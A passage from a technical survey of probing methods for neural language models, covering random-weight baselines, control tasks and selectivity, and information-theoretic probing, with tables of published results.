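In the untrained encoder, each word in the vocabulary has its own embedding of 500 random numbers, so the vector for *dog* is no closer to the one for *cat* than to the one for *the*. A probe therefore can't generalize from one word to another, but it can learn the usual tag for *dog*, which has the same vector wherever it occurs. With all the data, probes on these random embeddings scored 90.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.6 percent on supertags, almost exactly what a lookup table would score. Trained embeddings did not do significantly better. This makes the high scores of static vectors in the early translation studies look like even weaker evidence of grammar.

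The LSTM layers add information about neighboring words. At each step, an LSTM multiplies the new word's vector and its previous state by fixed matrices and combines the results. Random matrices scramble these vectors in the same way every time, so different words still leave different traces. Gates control how much of the old state the LSTM keeps. With weights this small, the gates are about half open, so a word's trace roughly halves with each further word. In "the saw", the vector for *saw* contains a strong trace of *saw* and a weaker one of *the*.

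Given enough labeled sentences, a probe can learn that this combination goes with the noun tag. It can then correctly tag the second *saw* in "the cat saw the saw", which a lookup table can't. That would explain why the untrained encoder's first LSTM layer scored higher than its embeddings, by almost 4 points on parts of speech and almost 14 on supertags.

Zhang and Bowman describe this as memorizing configurations of words and their tags, but some of it may be more general. A probe that has seen thousands of nouns after *the* could learn to label almost any word in that position as a noun, including words it hasn't seen before. Engineers have long used random networks this way in reservoir computing. They keep a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only a classifier on its output, so any grammar the system learns is in the classifier.

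Transformers with random weights also preserve their input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a decoder-only transformer with randomly chosen weights, the type behind most current language models, almost surely gives any two different prompts different vectors at the last token, and that this remains true during training. The proof uses the fact that the distance between the two vectors is a very smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random choice of weights has zero probability of landing in. The first case is ruled out because it is easy to find weights that make the distance nonzero. The theorem guarantees that the information is in the vector, though a simple probe may be unable to read it.

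### What changes with less probe data

Cutting the probe's training set to 1 percent leaves a few hundred sentences, so many more test words are new to the probe, and even the most-frequent-tag baseline drops from 89.9 to 81.8 percent on parts of speech. The untrained encoder's accuracy also falls because combinations of words repeat much less often than single words. With all the data, its first LSTM layer beat its embeddings on parts of speech by almost 4 points. With 1 percent, the LSTM layer scored 74.5 percent and the embeddings about 79. The added context lowered accuracy because the LSTM layer gave the same word a different vector in nearly every sentence, and the probe had too few examples to learn what those vectors had in common.

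With 1 percent of the labels, the best language model scored 94.8 percent on parts of speech. That was only about 2 points below its score with all the labels, and higher than the untrained encoder's score with all of them. Memorization in the probe can't easily explain this result, because the probe had seen far fewer words and combinations. On supertags, the language model lost about 9 points and scored slightly lower than the untrained encoder did with all the labels.

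Reducing the probe's training data is a simple way to limit memorization without sorting the vocabulary, but it also makes everything else harder to learn. A few hundred sentences can't contain good examples of all 1,327 supertags, so a low score may only mean that the probe had too little data. Comparing trained and untrained encoders at several training-set sizes is safer than relying on a single size.

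### Predicting the neighbors

If the untrained encoder did well because the probe could recover neighboring words, it should be possible to identify those words from the encoder's vectors. Zhang and Bowman tested this by training a probe to name a word some positions away from the current one. In "I love NLP", for example, the probe would receive the vector for *NLP* and predict *I*. The possible answers were about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus.

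The untrained encoders beat all the trained ones. Their first layer did better on immediate neighbors and their second on more distant words, so even without training, the deeper layer's vectors covered a wider stretch of text.

Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained encoders capture syntax. Probes recovered nearby words less accurately from the trained encoders than from the untrained ones, but they tagged parts of speech more accurately. If tagging accuracy depended only on recovering nearby words, the untrained encoders should have given better tagging results, so training must have added other information to the vectors that helps with grammar.

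This is a good argument about the difference between trained and untrained encoders, but it is weaker evidence about the accuracy they share, since a probe on the language model could still be recalling the usual tag for most words. Another weakness is that the target words exclude *the*, *of*, *to* and other very common words, which are the most useful neighbors for working out a part of speech. A trained encoder might preserve those better than an untrained one while losing information about rarer words, and this test would not detect this.

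### What the baseline can rule out

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, explains that random-weight models test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. In a probing study, the readout is the probe. If a trained network scores clearly higher than an untrained one, these three factors cannot account for its whole score.

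The baseline can also show that a pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training. In most of Zhang and Bowman's trained encoders, probes predicted part of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, as in Belinkov and colleagues' translation systems. But the untrained encoder showed the same pattern, with 93.7 percent accuracy from the first layer and 90.5 percent from the second. The first layer's advantage alone is therefore weak evidence about what a network learns from training on translation.

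The trained and untrained networks need to have the same architecture for their scores to be comparable. With all the probe data, the untrained encoder scored 85.4 percent on supertags, and a left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences scored 84.9. The untrained encoder had access to the words on both sides, and a supertag often depends on what comes next, so this result doesn't mean that the language model had learned nothing about syntax. With 1 percent of the probe data, the language model scored 76.2 percent and the untrained encoder scored 62.0.

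Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one also doesn't measure the network's knowledge of grammar, because the probe's memory and the network's knowledge can cover the same words. A probe on an untrained network can get a test word right just by remembering its tag, even if the trained network does encode that tag. The difference of 3.2 points on parts of speech looks small partly because the untrained score of 93.8 percent left little room for improvement. Training the network cut the error rate by about half, from 6.2 to 3.0 percent.

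The baseline may also exaggerate how much a probe could memorize from a trained network, because the untrained encoders preserved neighboring words better. A margin over random weights shows that training helped, but not what it added. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so a probe that has learned the tag of *Tuesday* will probably get *Wednesday* right. Whether that counts as encoding part of speech depends on how abstract a category the researcher has in mind.

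### Random transformers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the baseline into a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish.) The test probes the trained network and many random copies of it, and counts how many copies do at least as well. For *B* copies, the *p*-value is

(1 + number of copies that match or beat the trained network) / (*B* + 1).

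With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

The paper applies this to BERT with linear probes. With 500 sentences, part-of-speech accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier work had found, but only those layers did significantly better than the random copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers came closer to significance. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already available from the words and is preserved even when they pass through random layers.

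This result casts more doubt on probing than Zhang and Bowman's, whose untrained encoder did very badly with a similar number of sentences. The difference may be partly due to architecture. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so a word's embedding can reach the top of a random network fairly intact, while an LSTM layer replaces its input with its output.

Training helped more clearly in other comparisons. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes for properties of whole texts, such as topic or language, were 94 percent accurate on Pythia-1B and 84 percent accurate on the same model before training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses partly trained versions of the language model OLMo-3 instead of untrained ones. Even with a million labels, the probe's error was 28.6 percent on the 7-billion-weight model after 10,000 training steps and 11.1 percent on the released version.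 A large labeled set nearly made up for the lack of training in the part-of-speech experiment, but it didn't here, presumably because nearby words reveal much less about properties such as whether a statement is true.

A researcher can also randomize only part of a network. In a test on place names in Pythia-160M, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the layers above them. A linear probe on the embeddings explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38 percent by the top of the network with random layers, and rose slightly with trained ones. Most of the geographic information that the probe could read was therefore already in the embeddings. Comparing the trained network only with a fully random one would have attributed all of this information to training, without showing where in the network it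 was.

The problem also affects methods that use no labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large learned set, and researchers often have a language model describe each feature and then score the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized versions of them (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). The scores were often similar for the trained and randomized versions, especially for the larger models.

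The control condition shows how much the scores depend on word identity. When each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, so that *dog* no longer had a consistent embedding, the scores fell to near chance. The average score did not reflect one difference between the randomized and trained models. In the randomized models, features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

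Some methods do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for concepts in the raw dimensions of a model's activations, without training a classifier. It found none of the 175 concepts it looked for in random versions of a Qwen and a Gemma model, and 11 in a random Mistral model. The random models still scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes this to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers.

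Changing a network's activations to test what they do isn't a complete safeguard either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that swaps part of an activation between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The method first has to learn which part of the activation corresponds to which step of the algorithm. When this mapping could be a powerful nonlinear function, the method reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialized language models that couldn't do the task. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough. As in the part-of-speech experiment, the added classifier or mapping had less to learn when the network was trained.

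## Random labels as a test of what the probe can memorize

Hewitt and Liang replaced the linguistic labels with random ones and compared how well the same probe learned each set of labels. Unlike an untrained baseline, which replaces the trained network with a random one, this test keeps the trained network. Their control task uses arbitrary labels, like Bisazza and Tump's dummy feature, but a researcher can build it to match a given linguistic task.

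### One label per word, in every sentence

In a control task, the researcher gives each word type a random label and keeps it the same throughout the training and test sets. For part of speech in the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags, *dog* might get the tag for past-tense verbs and *lit* the tag for commas. Hewitt and Liang drew the labels in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the corpus.

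To predict this label, the probe has to identify the word *dog* from the activation and output the label paired with *dog* in training.

Hewitt and Liang's second linguistic task, dependency edge prediction, was to find each word's head in the sentence. The possible answers are the words of the sentence, so their number varies with its length and a fixed set of labels doesn't work. Hewitt and Liang instead assigned each word type one of three rules at random, with equal probability: the word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If *the* gets the third rule, it attaches to *lamp* in "the dog lit a lamp", although its real head is *dog*.

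Control accuracy can be no higher than that of a perfect memorizer, which gets every familiar word right and guesses on the rest. With the invented figures used earlier, that limit is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 96 percent.

Hewitt and Liang then subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on its control task.

In the same invented example, a probe that only looked up words scored 88.4 percent on the real tags, because words such as *saw* can have more than one tag. Its selectivity would be −7.6 points. A clearly positive selectivity thus requires something that only the real labels have, such as similar activations for words with the same tag.

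### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers that reads text in both directions. They trained their probes on the first layer's activations for 39,832 sentences. For parts of speech, they compared a linear probe with MLPs with one or two hidden layers. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which uses a single weight matrix to score how well two words' activations fit together as word and head.

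The table gives accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points. The default MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang picked the settings for the restricted versions by hand to keep both accuracy and selectivity high.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | – | – | – |
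| Bilinear, default | – | – | – | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear, restricted | – | – | – | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, restricted | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

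The default linear probe and the one-layer MLP were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, at 97.2 and 97.3 percent. But the MLP also learned the random labels with 92.8 percent accuracy, so its part-of-speech accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71.2 percent of the random labels right.

On dependency edges, the one-layer MLP did slightly better on the random rules than on real syntax. This task makes the choice of probe harder, because the MLPs were also 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe. Some of that advantage may be syntax that a bilinear function can't reach, and some may be better memory for words. (The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

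### Which restrictions reduced memorization

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of constraining the probe. Limiting its size worked best for parts of speech. When they cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 12.2 on the control task. They limited the linear probe similarly by restricting the rank of its matrix, so that it could use only ten directions in the space of activations.

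The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorize. These two small probes each have roughly 10,700 weights and differ mainly in the MLP's ReLU function, but the MLP learned 80.6 percent of the random labels and the linear probe 64.0 percent. The small MLP also memorized more than the default linear probe, which has about four times as many weights.

Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, but it reduced accuracy on dependency edges too much. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, helped on both tasks, especially on edges, but only at certain strengths.

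Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, randomly sets some of the probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training. It did little to improve the selectivity of the MLPs on parts of speech, and at a rate of 0.4 it lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Stopping training early also made little difference on parts of speech, although it helped the MLPs on edges. This is probably because researchers use both methods to keep a probe from doing well on its training set but badly on its test set, and memorizing words doesn't cause that gap when the same words appear in both sets.

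The bilinear probe was an exception. With dropout at 0.4, its selectivity rose to 16.7, about twice that of the restricted version in the table, and its accuracy was only 0.6 points lower than that version's. These figures contradict Hewitt and Liang's statement that the right choice of probe beat dropout in all cases.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, give similar advice based on a much larger search. They trained part-of-speech probes on a multilingual version of BERT in English, French and Spanish, with over 10,000 combinations of settings. Smaller probes were usually better, and a little weight decay helped. Stopping before about 24,000 training steps could make a probe worse, and training for much longer helped little.

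Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked the settings by a rival measure, which keeps the real labels and randomizes the activations. They reported that the two rankings "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They justified this by noting that correlations were just as low when they kept to one measure and switched from accuracy to the probe's training loss. These results more naturally suggest that the choice of the best probe depends heavily on how a researcher scores the probes.

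### The two layers of ELMo

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, as in the translation systems. Hewitt and Liang compared the selectivity of these two layers and of an untrained LSTM that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Activations | Linear probe, accuracy | Selectivity | MLP, accuracy | Selectivity |
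|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With a linear probe, the first layer has 0.6 points higher accuracy than the second, but the second has 5.4 points higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested that because the first layer is closer to the word vectors, a probe can more easily identify the word and use it as a clue to the tag. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy comes from word identity, and the layer may not encode part of speech better than the second.

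The second layer and the untrained LSTM show the same effect more clearly. The linear probe's selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the second layer, though accuracy was nearly equal on the two. A probe on the second layer had less information about word identity, so it must have used something else to predict parts of speech. Comparing accuracy alone with the untrained baseline would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

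Selectivity goes up whenever words become harder to recognize, even if the encoding of grammar stays the same, so the second layer's higher selectivity doesn't prove that it encodes part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang left the question open. The reversal was also less general than they wrote. For dependency edges, it held with the MLP, but with the bilinear probe the first layer scored higher on both measures, with 89.7 percent accuracy and 6.7 selectivity, compared with 84.5 and 6.2 for the second layer.

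### What control accuracy measures

A probe that can memorize random labels hasn't necessarily memorized the real ones. Rosa and colleagues raised this objection in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns when the data contain them, but random labels remove those patterns. The probe can then only memorize, so it may behave differently on the control task than on real tags.

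Their own comparison of seen and unseen words, which kept the real labels, found a gap as small as 1.6 points for an MLP on contextual vectors, while Hewitt and Liang's MLP learned over 90 percent of its random labels. The two studies used different models, languages and words, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They are still compatible, because a probe may be able to store a label for nearly every common word but gain little from doing so, since the activations already group words by part of speech.

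*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which argues for using the most accurate probe available, also criticizes control tasks for lacking the ambiguity of real language, since a word like *love* is always a noun or always a verb in them. It adds that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for new words and needs no learned parameters. The paper also questions whether memorization should count against a probe, since people learn much of their language, including its words, by memorizing.

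The point about ambiguity is correct and explains why a pure lookup table gets a negative selectivity. The point about human memory seems weaker, because probing has to distinguish what the network learned from what the probe memorized. A network might well have learned from its training text that *dog* is a noun, but a probe that memorized the tag from the treebank learned it from the annotators' labels.

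The two sides also disagree about what the probes' errors show. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often mistook singular proper nouns ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones, while the linear probe did this much less. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name into a distinction that ELMo itself may not make. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* replies that more accurate probes make fewer mistakes overall and so mislead less. The two probes' accuracies, 97.3 and 97.2 percent, are too close for the errors to be strong evidence for either view.

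Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) got a more damaging result with a different kind of probe in *Probing via Prompting*. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the text, with no classifier on top. They gave the model a sentence followed by the word in question, and had it predict a special token that stood for the tag. They compared this probe with an MLP and a logistic regression, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

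| Probe | Trained, part of speech | Trained, control | Selectivity | Random, part of speech | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random network, prompting barely beat the majority baseline of 12.58 percent, so it seemed to learn the least by itself of the three probes, yet it had the worst selectivity. Li and colleagues traced this contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If that were true, a probe should do about as well on the control task with any network. But when they randomized GPT-2, prompting fell from 74.48 to 7.66 percent on the control task, and both classifiers fell too.

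Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. The random labels come only from the probe's training data, but the probe also needs activations that tell words apart, and some networks supply these better than others. Hewitt and Liang relied on this when they compared ELMo's layers, although they also wrote that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". The effect of training also varies between networks. Their untrained LSTM made random labels easier to learn than ELMo did, while random weights in GPT-2 made them harder to learn.

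Prompting can also memorize. On the trained GPT-2 under study, it learned nearly three quarters of the arbitrary labels. Its failure on random weights may only mean that a prefix can't steer an untrained network. Selectivity is best treated as a property of a probe and a set of activations together, so it is safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

### Selectivity depends on shared words

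A control task keeps any overlap between the training and test sets and uses it to measure how much a probe can memorize. The probe can learn to predict a test word's random label only if that word also occurs in the training set. Without shared words, control accuracy would fall to chance for every probe, no matter how much it could memorize, and high selectivity would show only that the probe did better than chance on the linguistic task.

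In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia models at 19 points in their training, on 12 tasks. In five of these, the probe had to predict a statistic, such as how likely a token is after the one before it. The training and test sets contained different tokens or token sequences, so the control probe had no way to predict its random targets. It did worse than always predicting the average, which gave it a negative score. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's, so it was higher than the real probe's own score. For some of these tasks it exceeded 1, the highest score a probe can get.

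Selectivity was negative throughout training for two other tasks, predicting the distance between a word and its head and predicting a word's depth in the syntax tree. The test sets for these tasks did share words with the training sets. Wang and colleagues explain that word identity is easy to read from the activations, while distance and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence. The accuracy of the real probes still rose as the models trained, so negative selectivity doesn't prove that the network lacks the property.

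Differences in overlap also make selectivity hard to compare between languages. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset for African languages, by giving every distinct word a random tag. They probed seven models in six languages, using an MLP with 50 hidden units. For each model's best layer, selectivity ranged from −0.82 points for Igbo in AfriBERTa to 43.13 for isiXhosa in Nguni-XLMR, a model adapted to isiXhosa and three related languages.

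They attribute the low figures for Igbo to how little text from its language family the models had seen. That can't be the whole explanation, because AfriBERTa trained on Igbo and not on isiXhosa, yet its selectivity for isiXhosa was 30.87. Selectivity is probably higher for isiXhosa because the language builds long words from many prefixes and suffixes, so more of the test words are new to the probe and it can recover fewer random labels. Comparing models on the same language avoids this problem, since the words stay the same. On isiXhosa, the general-purpose model XLM-R scored 38.15, about 5 points less than its adapted version.

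Selectivity also depends on the details of training. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), Starace, Papakostas and colleagues report that an MLP averaged 96 percent on 17 part-of-speech tags and 63 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 33. They stopped the control probe after as many training steps as the real probe had needed. Random labels usually take longer to learn, so the control probe might have scored higher with more training. There is no agreed threshold for selectivity, and a figure from one setup can't serve as the standard for another.

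Wang and colleagues also subtracted a control from a measure other than accuracy, namely how strongly the language model's training signal pointed along the directions that a probe used. When they trained part-of-speech probes on a sixty-fourth of the labeled data, the peak of this measure was typically about three times as high as with all the data. After they subtracted the same measure for a control probe, the peak hardly differed between the two amounts of data. So a control can cancel out effects of the probe's training that are unrelated to the property.

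### Control labels for other shortcuts

Random labels test whether a probe has memorized words only if each word keeps the same label every time it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, leaves out this condition and describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". Some recent studies run the test without that condition. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted activations into three classes according to the evidence a model had for answering a question, with accuracies of 69 to 91 percent. After the researchers shuffled the labels, average accuracy was 33.2 percent, which is chance for three classes.

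Training a probe on random labels is a useful check that no labels have leaked into the test. But when each example draws its own label, even a probe with a perfect memory can only guess on new examples, so it will score at chance whether or not it recognized words or phrases from its training set. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each multiple-choice question about an image one fixed, random answer letter. That tests memory for questions only if the same question can appear in both training and test.

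Random labels can also expose shortcuts other than memorization. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports MLP probes that predicted a model's answer to short tasks, such as naming an object's color. A probe passed if the right answer was among its ten best guesses at least 10 percent of the time and its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy and that of a control probe trained on random labels, was at least 5 points. On object colors, probes of Llama and Gemma models scored between 82 and 88 percent, but their control probes scored between 88 and 96 percent. Probes of all six models studied passed this task on accuracy but failed it on selectivity. The test objects were all new, so the control probes can't have memorized them. They had probably learned which colors were common, and ten guesses cover most of those.

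Another option is to design the data so that word identity is useless to the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that memorization is not a concern for probes of how models count characters, because the token's identity alone would give a probe no basis for an answer. When this argument holds, the design is better than a control task because it removes the shortcut instead of measuring it.

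For some data, the obvious shortcut is to predict a label from its position in the sequence. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks that track a changing state, such as whether a count is odd or even. Its control gives each sequence another sequence's full run of labels, which preserves how often each label occurs at each position. Control accuracy stayed at the level position alone could explain, while most of the real probes were almost perfect.

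Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, went further by building two controls for position. They studied chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They copied the activation at each token of a chain into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. They then trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 reasoning tasks, testing each probe on questions left out of its training data.

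Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by detecting an activation's position in the chain. In the first control, all activations at a given position had the same random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's design but with positions in place of words. In the second, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position, so that every position kept its true success rate.

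The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The second control partly answers Rosa and colleagues' objection. The first control measures how well a probe can exploit position when it has nothing else to use, while the second measures how much position helps when the labels have the real success rates. For Llama, the second control scored only about 0.05 above chance, compared with 0.34 for the real probe. The real probes beat the second control on every task in both models, but on judging causes with Qwen, the real probe scored only 0.524, which was 0.042 above the control.

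Neither control accounts for the words in the chain. The activation at a token that states an intermediate result may recover the answer more often than the activation at a comma, so a probe could learn which tokens tend to succeed. Giving each token type its own random label, as Hewitt and Liang did, would show how easily a probe could use that shortcut.

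## Measuring information or effort instead of accuracy

In 2020 two teams proposed replacing a probe's accuracy with a quantity measured in bits. The first wanted to measure how much information the activations contain about the labels, regardless of how hard it is to extract. The second also wanted to account for that difficulty, in terms of how much labeled data or how large a probe the extraction requires.

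### Mutual information

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Tiago Pimentel and five colleagues, defines probing as estimating the mutual information between activations and labels. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the measure of uncertainty is entropy. If tag *t* has probability *p*(*t*), the entropy of the tags is

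*H*(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*).

Four equally likely tags have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one. Write *H*(*T* | *R*) for the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the activation *R*. The mutual information is then

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

Nobody can calculate *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, because nobody knows the true probability of each tag given an activation. A probe estimates those probabilities, and its average loss on new text, the cross-entropy, is

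cross-entropy = *H*(*T* | *R*) + *D*,

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative. Suppose a certain activation belongs to a noun three times out of four and otherwise to a verb, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. A probe that outputs 75 and 25 percent has an average loss of 0.81 bits. A probe that outputs 50 and 50 has a loss of 1 bit, and the extra 0.19 bits are its own error.

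Subtracting the loss from *H*(*T*) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information (apart from sampling error), and a better probe gives a tighter bound. The team concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has just learned the task. The team called this a false dichotomy because the two are the same under the team's definitions.

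Zhu and Rudzicz defended the distinction between the information in the activations and the quality of the probe. The loss equals *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + *D*, so a lower loss can come from more information in the activations (a higher *I*(*T*; *R*)) or from a better probe (a lower *D*). Their argument holds for comparing two losses, but because *D* can't be negative, no probe can get a low loss from activations that lack the information. Control tasks address a different worry, that the information may be only the word's identity.

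Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that randomizing the labels and randomizing the activations are nearly equivalent controls, and Belinkov repeats this in his review. But their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations, so it doesn't cover the control tasks it was meant for. In those tasks, designed by Hewitt and Liang, an activation that identifies the word also determines its label.

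### Why activations can't add information

The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem of information theory. For a sentence *S* and any function *f*,

*I*(*T*; *f*(*S*)) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).

A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. The team assumed that the network never gives the same vector to two different words in context. This is plausible, since there are far more possible vectors than sentences, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved something similar for decoder-only transformers. Under that assumption, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does.

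This is a problem for the team's own definition, because a perfect probe would give the same score to BERT, to the raw text and to an untrained network that represents different sentences differently. The score would measure how far English sentences determine their tags, rather than anything about BERT. The team accepted this and called the search for syntax in contextual vectors "nonsensical" under their definition. They recommended that later work define ease of extraction, but didn't attempt it themselves.

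### Gains over static vectors in eleven languages

In their experiments, the team measured how much BERT adds to what the word type alone reveals. They defined a control function *c*, which replaces a token's activation with a static vector for its type, and calculated

gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)).

One control used fastText, static vectors that draw on the pieces of each word. The other used one-hot vectors, which identify only the word type. The team probed multilingual BERT on Universal Dependencies treebanks in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table shows the uncertainty about part of speech, in bits, for five of the languages.

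| Language | Training tokens | Without a probe | With BERT | With fastText | With one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

For part-of-speech labels, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and its largest gain was 8.8 percent of the original entropy, in Korean. For dependency labels, where the probe received the vectors of a word and its head, BERT was ahead in every language, by margins ranging from 1.2 percent in Turkish to 12.2 percent in English. The team concluded that part of speech is a poor test of contextual representations because it is barely ambiguous for most words.

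The negative gains, such as those for Turkish and Tamil, can't be the true values. A BERT activation identifies the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT must contain at least as much information as fastText. Even the best of 50 probes did not extract all of it. The estimates therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can extract the information, even though the definition excludes this.

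The one-hot results also depend on train/test overlap. The team estimated that knowing the word type leaves only 0.09 bits of uncertainty about the tag in Tamil, though they warned that such estimates are too low for small treebanks. The one-hot probe left 1.57 bits. Much of the difference presumably comes from test words that were missing from the 6,329 training tokens, because a one-hot vector gives the probe no information about a word it hasn't seen. If so, much of BERT's 0.99-bit gain over one-hot vectors comes from those unseen words.

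The team didn't try to remove words shared between the training and test sets. They regarded memorization as a legitimate part of knowing a language and counted word identity as information about the tag like any other. The ideal probe in this framework has learned the true probabilities for every word, so shared vocabulary brings a real probe closer to the ideal. The gain does subtract the information that the word type provides. But a researcher can't determine from the mutual information whether BERT groups nouns together so that a probe could recognize a new one.

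### Paying for labels in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) starts from a transmission problem. Alice has a list of activations with their labels. Bob has only the activations, and Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label that the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send. A label with a probability of 50 percent takes 1 bit, one with 99 percent takes about 0.01 bits, and one with 1 percent takes about 6.6 bits.

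But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, and a fair count has to include the cost of getting it to him. Online coding does this indirectly:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure, and divide the data into blocks.
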